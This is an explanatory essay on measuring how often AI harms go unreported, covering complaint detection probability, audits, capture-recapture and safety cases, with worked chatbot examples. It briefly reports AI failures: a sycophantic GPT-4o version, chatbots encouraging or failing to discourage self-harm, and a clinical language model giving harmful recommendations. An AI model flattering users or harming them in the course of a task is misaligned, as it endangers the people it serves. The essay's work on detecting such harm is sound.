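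We can test this conclusion with the rule of three. Usually we take p, the chance that a harm is reported, as given and use the absence of reports to put an upper limit on the harm rate. Here we can be fairly sure that errors occur, so we can put an upper limit on p instead. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 244 devices misses 50 tumours a year, or 12,200 in total. If a year passed without a report, the upper limit on p would be 3/12,200, or about 1 in 4,000, and we would have learned far more about the reporting system than about the software.

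Manufacturers may not be breaking any rules, however. If a company sells a program that finds 95 percent of tumours, the program is arguably working as intended when it misses the other 5 percent, so a missed tumour may not count as a malfunction. The radiologist may also have caught a tumour that the program missed.

There is little other evidence either. According to HealthDay (2026), a study of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 found that researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness, so nearly all the rest have no equivalent of the APPROVe trial.

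### Looking for harm in health records

Drug regulators no longer rely only on reports from people who suspect a drug caused harm. After Vioxx was withdrawn, Kweder, an FDA official, told the Senate that trials before approval don't always reveal the full size of a risk. In 2007 Congress required the FDA to build a system of active surveillance, in which the regulator looks for harm instead of waiting for reports. In this system, called Sentinel, insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the FDA's searches on them and send back summary results.

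Analysts can look for a problem like rofecoxib's by finding people who started the drug and similar people who started a different painkiller, then counting the heart attacks in each group. This works even if the patients' doctors suspected nothing, because they already record prescriptions and heart attacks for treatment and billing.

Large numbers solve the problem that the doctor with 50 patients had. Among 500,000 men with a one-in-50 risk, analysts should expect 10,000 heart attacks a year, with a standard deviation of about 100. An excess of 300, or 3 percent, would be three standard deviations above the expected number. The main difficulty then is that doctors may have given the new drug to sicker people, who would have had more heart attacks anyway.

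*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* applies two study designs that help separate a drug's harm from other causes to British health records. A nested case–control study compares people who had a heart attack with similar people who did not, to see which group had taken the drug more often. A case-crossover study compares the same patient at different times, so lasting differences between people, such as smoking, largely cancel out.

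A cruder method is to watch the whole population. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5 percent while rofecoxib was on the market, and that they closely followed prescriptions for it and a similar drug, celecoxib. Stays for appendicitis and pneumonia did not follow the same pattern. This suggests that the drugs contributed to the rise, but other changes in those years, such as in how doctors diagnosed heart attacks, could also have contributed.

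Nothing comparable to Sentinel seems to exist for AI devices in 2026. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology, describes the closest thing, a European rule that requires manufacturers to actively and systematically collect data on how their devices perform in use. That goes well beyond waiting for complaints, but each manufacturer studies its own product, whereas the FDA can use Sentinel to check a drug without relying on the company that sells it.

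A Sentinel for AI would also need information that ordinary health records may not contain. A prescription record names the drug and the dose. To compare patients whose scans were analysed by AI, analysts would need to know which program and version analysed each scan, what result it gave and whether the doctor followed it. Versions change often. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a finding that 44.9 percent of the radiology AI devices in one study had received software updates. The FDA may also lack the staff to build such a system. Reuters reports that one of the agency's main units for assessing medical AI lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025.

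Individual health systems have shown that they can monitor AI tools for problems. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that false alarms increased over time in a prediction model that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationwide. They also describe a study of 16 clinics in Kenya where a language model made recommendations about patients' care. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed, and no serious harm that the investigators attributed to the model. The reviewers could find bad advice that nobody had complained about, but testing whether patients did worse overall required a comparison group.

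## Measuring how much harm goes unreported

The pharmacy chain's detection probability of 0.003 came from guesses. To replace them with measurements, the chain needs information from outside its complaint log. It can get this in several ways, though some measure only part of p.

### Test complaints

Staff could pose as customers, send in 100 complaints about wrong doses, and count how many reach the people who judge safety. If 60 arrive, a real complaint has roughly a 50 to 70 percent chance of getting through. State auditors did something similar when they called New York City's hotline about hiring tools.

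A tester already knows what went wrong and has decided to report it, so the test doesn't measure how often real users notice a harm, attribute it to the chatbot and decide to complain. It therefore gives only an upper limit on p. But if none of the 100 test complaints arrives, the chain can stop treating silence as evidence. The test complaints should also be worded like real ones, because a filter that passes "your chatbot gave me the wrong dose" may discard "felt funny after the tablets".

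Harm can also go unreported after an organisation has recorded it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* describes 15 cases of harm that American hospitals had recorded and were required to report to outside authorities, of which they reported five.

### Surveys of users

A survey can estimate how often people who know of a harm report it. If 40 customers say the chatbot gave them a wrong dose and two of them complained, the estimate is about 5 percent. But customers who never noticed a wrong dose can't mention it, so this figure is also higher than p. The chain also assumes that people remember correctly and that those who answer resemble those who don't.

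Surveys work poorly for rare harms because even a small error rate can produce more false reports than true ones. Suppose 10,000 customers respond, ten of them received a wrong dose, and three of the ten noticed. If 1 percent of the others report a wrong dose because they misunderstood the question or misremember what happened, the survey will contain about 100 false reports and three true ones. The chain would have to check each answer against the conversation.

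### Reviewing a random sample

Experts can read a random sample of all conversations, including those without complaints, and check which of the harms they find led to a complaint. This measures all three stages at once.

The US health department's inspector general did this for hospitals. An earlier investigation had found 299 cases of harm among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* checked whether the hospitals' own reporting and surveillance systems contained those cases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. The hospitals had not recorded 49 percent of these cases, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16 percent, so they had recorded between 35 and 51 percent.

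In 46 percent of the missing cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. Test complaints could not have revealed this problem, because a tester has already decided that harm occurred.

Random review takes a lot of time when harm is rare. If the chatbot gives a wrong dose in 1 conversation out of 1,000, a pharmacist has to read 30,000 conversations to find about 30 wrong doses, which takes 1,000 hours at two minutes each. AI models can read far more, though they miss some errors. If p is 0.003, probably none of the 30 customers who got a wrong dose complained, and by the rule of three, that would show only that p is below about 0.1.

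The chain can improve on this by using the review to estimate the total number of wrong doses. The review found 30 in 30,000 conversations, which suggests about 1,000 in a million. If the chain received three genuine complaints over that million, p is about 3/1,000, or 0.003. This is still rough, because chance could easily have produced one complaint or six.

Reviewers can find only what appears in a conversation. A pharmacist reading a transcript can recognise a wrong dose but cannot tell whether a user followed bad advice about her sister.

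### Checking past incidents

Back-testing means checking the complaint log for reports of a harm that the company knows occurred. Suppose an engineer discovers that the chatbot used an outdated dosage table for a week last March and gave 2,000 customers wrong doses. If the log contains four matching complaints, p was about 0.002 for that incident. If it contains none, p was probably below 3/2,000, or 0.0015.

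The company must choose incidents that it discovered by means other than user complaints. If it lists the incidents it remembers, many will be on the list because users complained about them, and the complaint channel will seem to catch more harm than it does. OpenAI would overestimate its channel this way if it used the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, as would Anthropic if it used the Claude Code faults of 2026. Any result also applies only to harms similar to the incidents chosen.

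### Combining complaints with an audit

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first batch probably contained about a fifth of the lake's fish. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from their records.

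A company can treat complaints as the first catch and an independent audit as the second. Suppose complaints reveal 40 cases of harm, the audit finds 30, and six cases appear in both. Then

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 6 = 200

p = 6/30 = 0.2

The two sources found 64 different cases between them, so about 136 are in neither. *Hepatitis A surveillance* calculates the sensitivity of a reporting system in an equivalent way, as the cases it found divided by the estimated total, here 40/200. *Hepatitis A surveillance* also uses a version of the formula, due to Chapman, that reduces bias in small samples:

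(40 + 1) × (30 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 ≈ 181

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 80 to 281, which corresponds to a p between 0.14 and 0.5. An overlap of six cases is too small for a precise estimate.

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four assumptions behind the method. The population must be clearly defined and closed, the analyst must be able to match cases reliably, the sources must be independent, and every case must have the same chance of appearing in each source. Poor matching alone can badly distort the estimate. If two of the six customers complained anonymously and the company can't link them to audited conversations, the overlap falls to four and the simple estimate rises to 300.

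### When the two sources are not independent

Dependence between the sources can bias the estimate in either direction. In each row of this table, 40 cases appear in complaints and 30 in the audit.

| How auditors choose conversations | True number of cases | Expected overlap | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 200 | 6 | 200 |
| They favour upset customers | 400 | 6 | 200 |
| They avoid cases that support staff have handled | 200 | 3 | 400 |

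In the second row, auditors are 2.25 times as likely to pick a case if the customer complained. This doubles the overlap, so the company estimates p at 0.2 when it is really 0.1. This error is the more worrying one because it makes the channel look better than it is. It is also a natural mistake, since conversations with upset customers are a sensible place to look for harm.

More sources can help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three, because assessing the dependence between two sources requires another one. But Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) show in *Recapture or Precapture?* that three may not be enough. Their lists from treatment services, arrests and probation contained 192,551 people in England with serious drug problems. Four statistical models, each with different assumptions about dependence,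 fitted the data perfectly but put the total at 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000. The data could not show which was right, although experts considered the highest figure infeasible.

Part of the difficulty was that agencies refer people to one another. If a court sends someone to treatment, that person's appearance on both lists doesn't help estimate how many people both lists missed. A company has the same problem if its support staff forward complaints to the auditors. The company should record how each case reached the audit and exclude forwarded cases from the overlap.

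A random audit solves the problem of dependence by design. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, explain that if one source is a simple random sample, chosen without regard to the other, the estimate is valid however unrepresentative the other source is. The estimate is therefore valid even though complaints come mostly from confident, sceptical users. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample after voluntary reporting has closed. Otherwise, contact from an auditor may prompt a customer to complain.

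If the company also knows what share of conversations the auditors read, it can use a more precise formula. Suppose they read a random 15 percent and find 24 cases that nobody complained about. Then

estimated total = 40 + 24/0.15 = 200

and the confidence interval narrows to about 141 to 259. But this formula assumes that auditors recognise every harm they read. If they overlook half, they will find only 12 new cases, and the estimate will drop to 120. The simpler formula would still give 40 × 15 / 3, or 200, provided the auditors are equally likely to overlook harms with and without complaints.

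### Harms that neither source detects

Neither formula counts harms that customers and auditors both fail to recognise. Suppose that, besides the 200 cases, 1,000 customers are slowly damaging their kidneys with doses that look normal to everyone. These cases appear in neither source, so the estimate stays at 200. The true p is 40/1,200, or about 0.03, instead of 0.2. A random audit doesn't help, because auditors who read these conversations see nothing wrong.

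A capture-recapture estimate can be wrong with no sign of it in the result. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending emails or changing records. Theodoro knew the true number of actions and tried to recover it from three incomplete records. When each log lost entries at random, the 95 percent interval contained the true number about 95 percent of the time. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the third record could not show, the interval contained the true number only 19 percent of the time, yet it was barely wider than before.

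The method can work in realistic settings. In a live experiment where equipment failures caused the losses, the interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs that Theodoro set aside count as failures. But Theodoro concludes that an analyst has to check the method's conditions by examining how the logs work, because a problem won't show up in the estimate. The pharmacy chain would therefore have to work out which wrong doses a pharmacist could not recognise from a transcript, and look for those another way, such as in health records.

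### Repeat reports of the same problem

Researchers can estimate underreporting without an audit if several people can report the same incident. Liu and colleagues used this approach to estimate how readily residents of New York and Chicago report problems, without knowing how many problems there were.

The first report shows that a fallen tree exists. The researchers then count only later reports, up to the time when the city inspects or repairs the damage or a fixed period runs out. They leave out the first report because every incident in the data has one, so including it would make residents look too diligent. The estimated reporting rate is

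λ = number of later reports / total time observed after first reports

Suppose the city observes 100 fallen branches for a combined 500 days after their first reports and receives 50 more reports. That is 0.1 reports per branch per day, so the first report of a branch takes ten days on average. A branch cleared after ten days has a 37 percent chance, or exp(−1), of never being reported. For every 63 such branches reported, about 37 others probably go unreported.

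The researchers started with 223,416 requests about New York street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020 and reduced them to 81,638 incidents. They estimated that it takes 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens for a hazardous tree in poor condition to be first reported. They estimated 111 and 221 days for damage involving roots, sewers or pavements, which is harder to spot.

The researchers could check their estimates against Tropical Storm Isaias because they knew when it had struck. They sorted the storm damage into 30 groups by predicted delay, and the groups' average predicted and actual delays were strongly correlated (0.88). For individual incidents the correlation was only 0.20, so the method predicts averages much better than single cases.

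Another reason for caution is that the researchers' main model treats 66 percent of incidents as ones that could never get a second report, perhaps because the request mattered to only one resident or because officials had marked the tree as reported. Repeat reports provide no information about how readily people report such incidents.

Most chatbot harms are probably of this kind, since a conversation usually has one witness. Liu and colleagues say the method does not easily handle private incidents, such as bed bugs in a flat, where the people who might report are likely to talk to one another. It should work better for a fault that many users encounter separately, and they suggest applying it to software bugs. Anthropic could in principle have counted repeat reports of the Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning. But its engineers would have had to recognise that complaints about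 forgetfulness and odd tool choices had the same cause, and a viral post would have meant the reports were no longer independent.

### Groups that appear too often among reports

Sometimes a company or regulator mainly wants to know whether a system harms one group more than others. Dai and colleagues compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the people exposed. A group may file more reports because it suffers more harm or because its members report more readily, and the report-to-incidence ratio (reports divided by harm) separates the two:

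over-representation = relative risk × (group's ratio / average ratio)

Relative risk is a group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, its relative risk must be at least β/b.

For example, suppose customers over 75 are 10 percent of the chatbot's users but file 20 percent of the complaints about wrong doses, so β is 2. If the chain assumes that these customers are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a wrong dose when they receive one, then they receive wrong doses at at least 1.6 times the average rate. If they might be twice as likely to report one, b is 2, and the complaints no longer show any extra risk.

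A company that runs an ordinary statistical test after every new complaint will eventually get a false alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which limit the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group, however often the analyst looks. They applied three versions to reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order the US reporting system received them. With β set to 2, the tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34, 61 and 69 reports, all by the end of March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were at higher risk. In practice, somebody would have had to suspect myocarditis before running the tests.

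The result depends on how accurate the assumption about b is. In a simulation with real mortgage data, the researchers looked for groups whose financially healthy applicants were denied loans unusually often. In one version, they made applicants with poor finances the most likely to complain, and one group's ratio reached 2.7 times the average. With β set to 1.6, the groups that the fastest test flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05. The other two tests did much better, at about 1.7, but needed many more reports.

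These tests can't show what a lack of complaints means, because they begin with the first report. They would also miss a fault that harms every group equally, and they estimate relative risk but not p.

### Are trends more reliable than totals?

Regulators and researchers often have only public information about AI harms. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn that a count of recorded incidents (N·h·p in the earlier notation) depends on how much people use AI, how often each use does harm, and how readily people report harm. They propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods, then checking whether harm per use has gone up or down.

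Mengesha and colleagues rank the evidence for each estimate in four tiers. The best is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports for driverless cars. Next is an estimate that combines several partial sources, followed by a range from experts. In the last tier, the analyst gives no estimate, because the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. They could not classify the trend for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, or for wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. Giving no estimate is sensible in such cases, because nobody knows enough to support a number.

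The main case study covers conversations in which Americans seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It counts a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them. No source had complete figures, so the study combines estimates of chatbot use with OpenAI's data on how often such conversations occur and how often its models respond badly.

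| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60 percent | 33 percent |

Total harm rose, but harm per conversation fell by about 44 percent, a pattern the researchers call "mitigating". After allowing for rough uncertainty in the estimates, they gave that label a probability of 58.6 percent, and gave 31.6 percent to the trend being unclassifiable. Even these probabilities may be too confident, because the researchers applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, and the figures for bad responses come from conversations that OpenAI described as challenging, which may not be typical.

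Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than totals because stable biases cancel out. The algebra supports them. If C is the number of recorded cases, then

(C₂/N₂) / (C₁/N₁) = (h₂/h₁) × (p₂/p₁)

If p is the same in both periods (for example, 0.003), the last term is 1, and the analyst can find the change in the harm rate without knowing p. This assumes the method of measurement stays fixed.

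Hospital data suggest that reporting can change a great deal. HHS OIG found in 2012 that hospitals had failed to record 86 percent of the harm to patients, compared with 49 percent in its 2025 report. The recorded share rose from 14 percent to between 35 and 51 percent, depending on how unclear cases are counted. If the true rate of harm had stayed the same, the recorded rate would still have risen by a factor of 2.5 to 3.6. Part of this change may not be real, because the two reports may not have covered the same recording systems. Still, taking the 2012 records as complete would have underestimated total harm by a factor of seven. The records were therefore more reliable for the trend than for the total, but not reliable enough to show whether hospitals had become safer.

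Counts based on news reports can be even less stable. Mengesha and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news stories, for harmful conversations about self-harm. They found two cases for 2024 and at least 10,014 for 2025. The increase came mainly from a couple of 2025 entries that described large numbers of users. Their own estimate of the harm had risen by a factor of only 1.7. They conclude that measuring harms this private requires surveys and data from the companies.

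A company that wants to rely on complaint trends can check whether p has changed by repeating the same random audit. If 6 of the 30 harms found in last year's audit led to complaints, and 12 of 30 did this year, complaints per conversation could have doubled without the chatbot becoming more dangerous.

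## Writing a safety argument that states its detection assumptions

After a company estimates its detection probability, it still has to state the estimate in its safety case, where a reader can check it. Engineers who certify cars and industrial machinery have long used a similar argument, called "proven in use", which infers safety from a clean record.

### Proven in use

Suppose a car maker wants to reuse a brake sensor that it designed before today's safety standards existed. Millions of cars have carried the sensor without trouble. Instead of redeveloping the sensor, the company can argue that this record shows it is safe. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, both allow this.

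A proven-in-use argument has four main conditions. The item must be essentially unchanged, its new use must be comparable to the old one, the company must know how many hours it has run, and someone must have recorded its failures effectively. Schlummer (2012), a German engineering thesis on such arguments for cars, lists the IEC 61508 requirements for an item with "field experience": an unchanged specification, ten systems in different applications, 100,000 operating hours and at least a year of records. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a railway standard that recommends a million hours and two years for its highest safety levels, with documentation of even minor changes.

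ISO 26262 grades hazards from A, the least serious, to D. Schlummer gives the hours the standard's 2010 draft required if the manufacturer had observed no dangerous incident. The last column assumes 400 hours of driving per car per year, a common figure in the industry.

| Grade | Highest acceptable rate of incidents | Incident-free hours required | Equivalent in cars driven for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
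| A | 1 in 10 million hours | 12 million | 30,000 |
| B and C | 1 in 100 million hours | 120 million | 300,000 |
| D | 1 in a billion hours | 1.2 billion | 3 million |

In every row, the required hours are 1.2 times the number that would produce one incident on average at the highest acceptable rate. The 1.2 comes from the same reasoning as the rule of three, with a lower level of confidence. If incidents occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is exp(−λT). ISO 26262 asks for 70 percent confidence, so the hours must be enough to give an item at the limit only a 30 percent chance of a clean record:

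exp(−λT) = 0.3, so λT = −ln(0.3) = 1.204

*The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, applies the same formula to the 2018 edition and also gets 12 million hours for a limit of one incident per 10 million hours. The industrial standard IEC 61508 uses 95 or 99 percent confidence, which raises the figure to 30 or 46 million hours. A car part whose true incident rate is exactly at the limit therefore has a 30 percent chance of passing, compared with 5 percent or less for an industrial part.

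The formula doesn't include the probability of detecting an incident. Hours count as incident-free if the manufacturer observed no incident, and manufacturers get much of their information from warranty claims. An owner whose warranty has expired may take a faulty car to an independent garage, and the manufacturer may never find out. If only one incident in ten reaches the manufacturer, 1.2 billion hours with no observed incident provide as much evidence as 120 million hours with full detection, which is enough for grade C but not for grade D.

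Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the calculation is valid only if failure detection is perfect, meaning that every failure was observed and recorded, including any that another failure masked. They also require that the software's future inputs have the same distribution as its past ones, and that a safety case document that these conditions hold. Their colleagues who assess software report that many developers would rather just "put in the numbers".

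In one of their examples, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. No number of operating hours could have revealed this dependence if the signal had always been there.

Analog Devices adds that companies don't hear about every software failure in the field. A glitch can vanish quickly and be hard to reproduce, a backup system can hide it, and people are used to tolerating glitches. Chatbot users have similar reasons for not complaining.

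### Why AI systems strain these conditions

A brake sensor can stay the same for ten years, but the model behind a chatbot may change several times a year. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) interprets the rule about unchanged items as requiring both the software's binary code and the processor chip to be completely identical. A company that relied on "proven in use" would then lose the benefit of its record if it retrained the model to improve it.

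The company may not control the changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications run on another company's model, which can change without notice. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, say that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build on. They also say that developers of the most advanced models do not currently provide one.

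Frequent model changes leave less evidence about each version. The pharmacy chain's chatbot handles about 33,000 conversations a month. If the model changes every month and each version is judged only on its own record, a month without complaints, at a detection probability of 0.003, gives an upper bound on wrong doses of 3 in 100 conversations. A million conversations with a single version and no complaints would lower that bound to 1 in 1,000.

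The old version's record is sometimes still useful. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes statistical methods that carry evidence over from one version to the next. Some of these methods require reasons to believe the change was an improvement. A company would need to get those reasons from tests, because the old version's complaint log can't show whether the new version is better.

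Comparable use is also hard to establish. A brake sensor measures much the same things in every car, but people can ask a chatbot anything, and their questions change when a new illness spreads or a newspaper recommends the service. As for recording failures, Wei and Heim (2026) report in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that some model developers have no channel through which users or the public can report harm. The existing forms don't always capture what harm occurred.

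Few AI systems could therefore pass a strict proven-in-use test. A company can still use its field record, but it has to state which conditions hold only approximately and how much that weakens the conclusion.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case has a main claim, such as "this chatbot is safe enough for adults who want general medical information". It supports that claim with smaller claims and evidence, together with an argument for why the evidence is good enough. Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence, including field data, tests and expert judgment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the case must specify the scope in which it is valid, and that reviewers should presume a system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Under that presumption, a company can rely on an empty complaint log only if it shows why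 a harmful system would have produced complaints.

A detection assumption links the log to the claim. It is a statement of how likely users are to notice a given harm, attribute it to the AI and report it, with the evidence for each step. A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it, such as "The spam filter may be deleting complaints about doses." The company can answer this defeater by sending test complaints through the filter. If it can't answer a defeater, it has to weaken the claim or record the remaining doubt.

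Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method that presents the positive argument, the doubts about it and the risk that remains. They also ask authors to look for simplifications that are strictly false and to show that each is "true enough" for the decision. The calculation for silence makes at least one such simplification by treating conversations as independent.

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision already made. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for advanced AI could become paper safety if developers write them only to justify a release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only part of the argument. Similarly, a lack of complaints should support a safety case that rests mainly on other evidence.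 Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

### Rewriting the claim

The argument "no complaints, therefore safe" omits most of what a reviewer needs, including the harm, the period, the number of users and the version of the system. It also depends on the unstated assumption that people would have complained if the harm had occurred.

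Suppose a hospital group runs a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and medicines. One fault it worries about is that answers could break off partway through, perhaps just before a warning. Its claim could read:

> From January 1 to June 30, 2026, version 3.1 handled 500,000 conversations on the hospital's website. The safety team received no complaint about an answer breaking off. At least 90 percent of users would notice this fault, all who noticed would attribute it to the chatbot, and 2 to 5 percent of those would get a complaint through to the team. With 95 percent confidence, answers therefore broke off in at most 1 in 3,000 conversations.

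The hospital should also give the source of each probability. In this example, it showed complete and broken answers to 100 volunteers, and 97 of them noticed the breaks. Attribution is easy because the broken answer is on the screen. The reporting probability comes from an outage in the previous year. According to server records, the outage cut off 2,000 answers, and it led to 60 complaints, or 3 percent.

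The claim covers one kind of harm because a log that mixes several kinds can be misleading. Salako and Muhammad consider software that decides whether to override a self-driving car's next move. The software can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. They show that if the records don't distinguish these failures, even an analyst who tries to make cautious allowance for this can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

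The chatbot can likewise fail in two ways, by sending a healthy person to the emergency room or by telling someone having a heart attack to rest. The healthy person loses an evening and may well complain, but the person having a heart attack may be too ill to do so. If the log records both errors as "bad medical advice", the hospital can't tell which one its users are reporting.

The safety argument should list the defeaters next to the claim. One is that the fault that cuts off answers might also freeze the feedback button, preventing affected users from complaining. This is the kind of masked failure that concerns Ladkin and Littlewood. The outage is evidence against this defeater only if the same sort of fault caused it, so engineers should also reproduce a broken answer on a test page and try the button.

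Another possible defeater is that the conversations aren't independent. If the 500,000 conversations came from 200,000 people, each of whom would complain at most once, the hospital can count people instead. The limit is then 3/(200,000 × 0.018), or 1 in 1,200. If the hospital had decided in advance to tolerate a rate of 1 in 1,000, the claim still holds, and treating the conversations as independent is an acceptable simplification.

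### One silent log and three kinds of harm

The same log contains no complaints about two other harms. One is plausible but wrong advice, such as telling a user that two medicines are safe together when they aren't. The other is unequal quality, here meaning that the chatbot makes more mistakes when people write to it in Polish than in English.

The hospital has weaker information about plausible wrong advice. It showed volunteers some wrong answers about medicines, and 30 percent noticed. Since the volunteers knew they were in a test, the hospital treats 30 percent as the highest believable figure and 5 percent as the lowest. The attribution figures are its doctors' estimates of how often a patient who felt ill would blame the chatbot instead of the illness or the medicine. The hospital uses the same range for reporting as before.

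| | Broken answers | Plausible wrong advice | Worse answers in Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice probability | 0.9 to 1 | 0.05 to 0.3 | unknown |
| Attribution probability | 1 | 0.2 to 0.5 | unknown |
| Report probability | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.05 | unknown |
| Detection probability (p) | 0.018 to 0.05 | 0.0002 to 0.0075 | unknown, perhaps zero |
| Upper limit at the lowest p | 1 in 3,000 | 3 in 100 | none |
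| Upper limit at the highest p | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 1,250 | none |
| What the hospital will tolerate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | a gap of 1 percentage point |

For broken answers, both limits are below 1 in 1,000, so the absence of complaints supports the claim throughout the range, and the hospital doesn't need to know exactly how often users complain.

At the lowest p, the absence of complaints about wrong advice excludes only rates above 3 in 100, which is thirty times what the hospital will tolerate. It is still some evidence that the rate is lower. If the chatbot gave wrong advice in 1 conversation out of 100, there would be 5,000 cases and one expected complaint, so the chance of receiving no complaints would be 37 percent. At the tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance would be 90 percent. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the tolerable one is about 0.41, so a reviewer who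 thought the two equally likely should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 29 percent.

At the lowest p, the half-million conversations without complaints provide as much evidence as a doctor reading 100 random ones and finding no errors, which would take less than four hours. Doctors could support the limit of 1 in 1,000 by reading 3,000 random conversations and finding no errors, provided they recognised every error. The claim would then no longer depend on users.

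A lack of complaints about answers in Polish provides no evidence for or against their safety. Like a rejected job applicant, a Polish speaker can't compare her case with other people's. The complaint form may also be only in English.

The hospital should therefore leave the log out of this part of its safety case and compare the English and Polish answers directly. Suppose doctors grade the replies to 1,000 questions in each language and find 40 errors in English and 70 in Polish. The gap is 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 5. If the chatbot were equally accurate in both languages, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The hospital could find such a gap with 2,000 questions, even though its complaint log stayed empty through half a million conversations.

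### When to reopen the argument

A safety claim based on a lack of complaints applies to one system, one group of users and one complaint channel. If any of these changes, the hospital has to check whether the claim still holds.

Each model update restarts the count of conversations without complaints. At a p of 0.018, the hospital needs about 167,000 such conversations to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 for broken answers. Its chatbot takes two months to reach that number, so if the hospital updates the model every month, it will never collect enough. An update can also lower p, for instance if the new model explains its mistakes more persuasively and fewer users notice them.

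Salako and Muhammad describe an approach for self-driving cars called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company puts a few vehicles on the road and uses their safe operation to justify adding more. A hospital could similarly release a new model to a few users first. But it would have to keep the group small until enough time had passed for harm to be detected, which could take years for kidney damage.

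New users may complain less readily than the people in the original estimate. If the hospital puts the chatbot on waiting-room touchscreens without a feedback button, those conversations add nothing to the evidence. The hospital should leave them out of N and restrict the claim to the website.

Changes to the complaint channel are easy to overlook. For a proven-in-use argument, engineers analyse changes to the item and its surroundings, and they can treat a change as harmless if it definitely doesn't affect the safety of the whole system. Moving a chatbot's feedback button to another page might seem to pass that test, because the chatbot's answers stay the same. But fewer people complain about those answers after the move, so the absence of complaints becomes weaker evidence of safety.

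The hospital can calculate how far p may fall before the claim about broken answers fails. With 500,000 conversations and a tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000,

lowest acceptable p = 3/(500,000 × 0.001) = 0.006

The claim would still hold if p were somewhat lower than the estimate of 0.018. But if a website redesign cut reporting to a tenth of its previous level, p would be 0.0018 and the limit would rise to 1 in 300. The claim would then fail, even though nobody had complained and the chatbot had not changed.

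*Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, proposes that independent auditors check every year how a company records failures. The company would also report every failure, software change and unforeseen change in operating conditions to an independent assessor, who would certify whether the safety case was still valid. This would be a heavy burden for a company whose chatbot changes every week.

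A lighter approach is to state in advance how much the system can change while the argument still applies. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvements from better prompting and supporting software, as well as some further training. Once the system exceeds these limits, the developer must write a new case.

### Indicators that watch the assumptions

The hospital may not learn that p has fallen unless it keeps measuring p. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, organises this kind of monitoring around safety performance indicators. Each indicator pairs a measurement with a threshold and links both to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt and somebody has to review it, even if nobody has been hurt.

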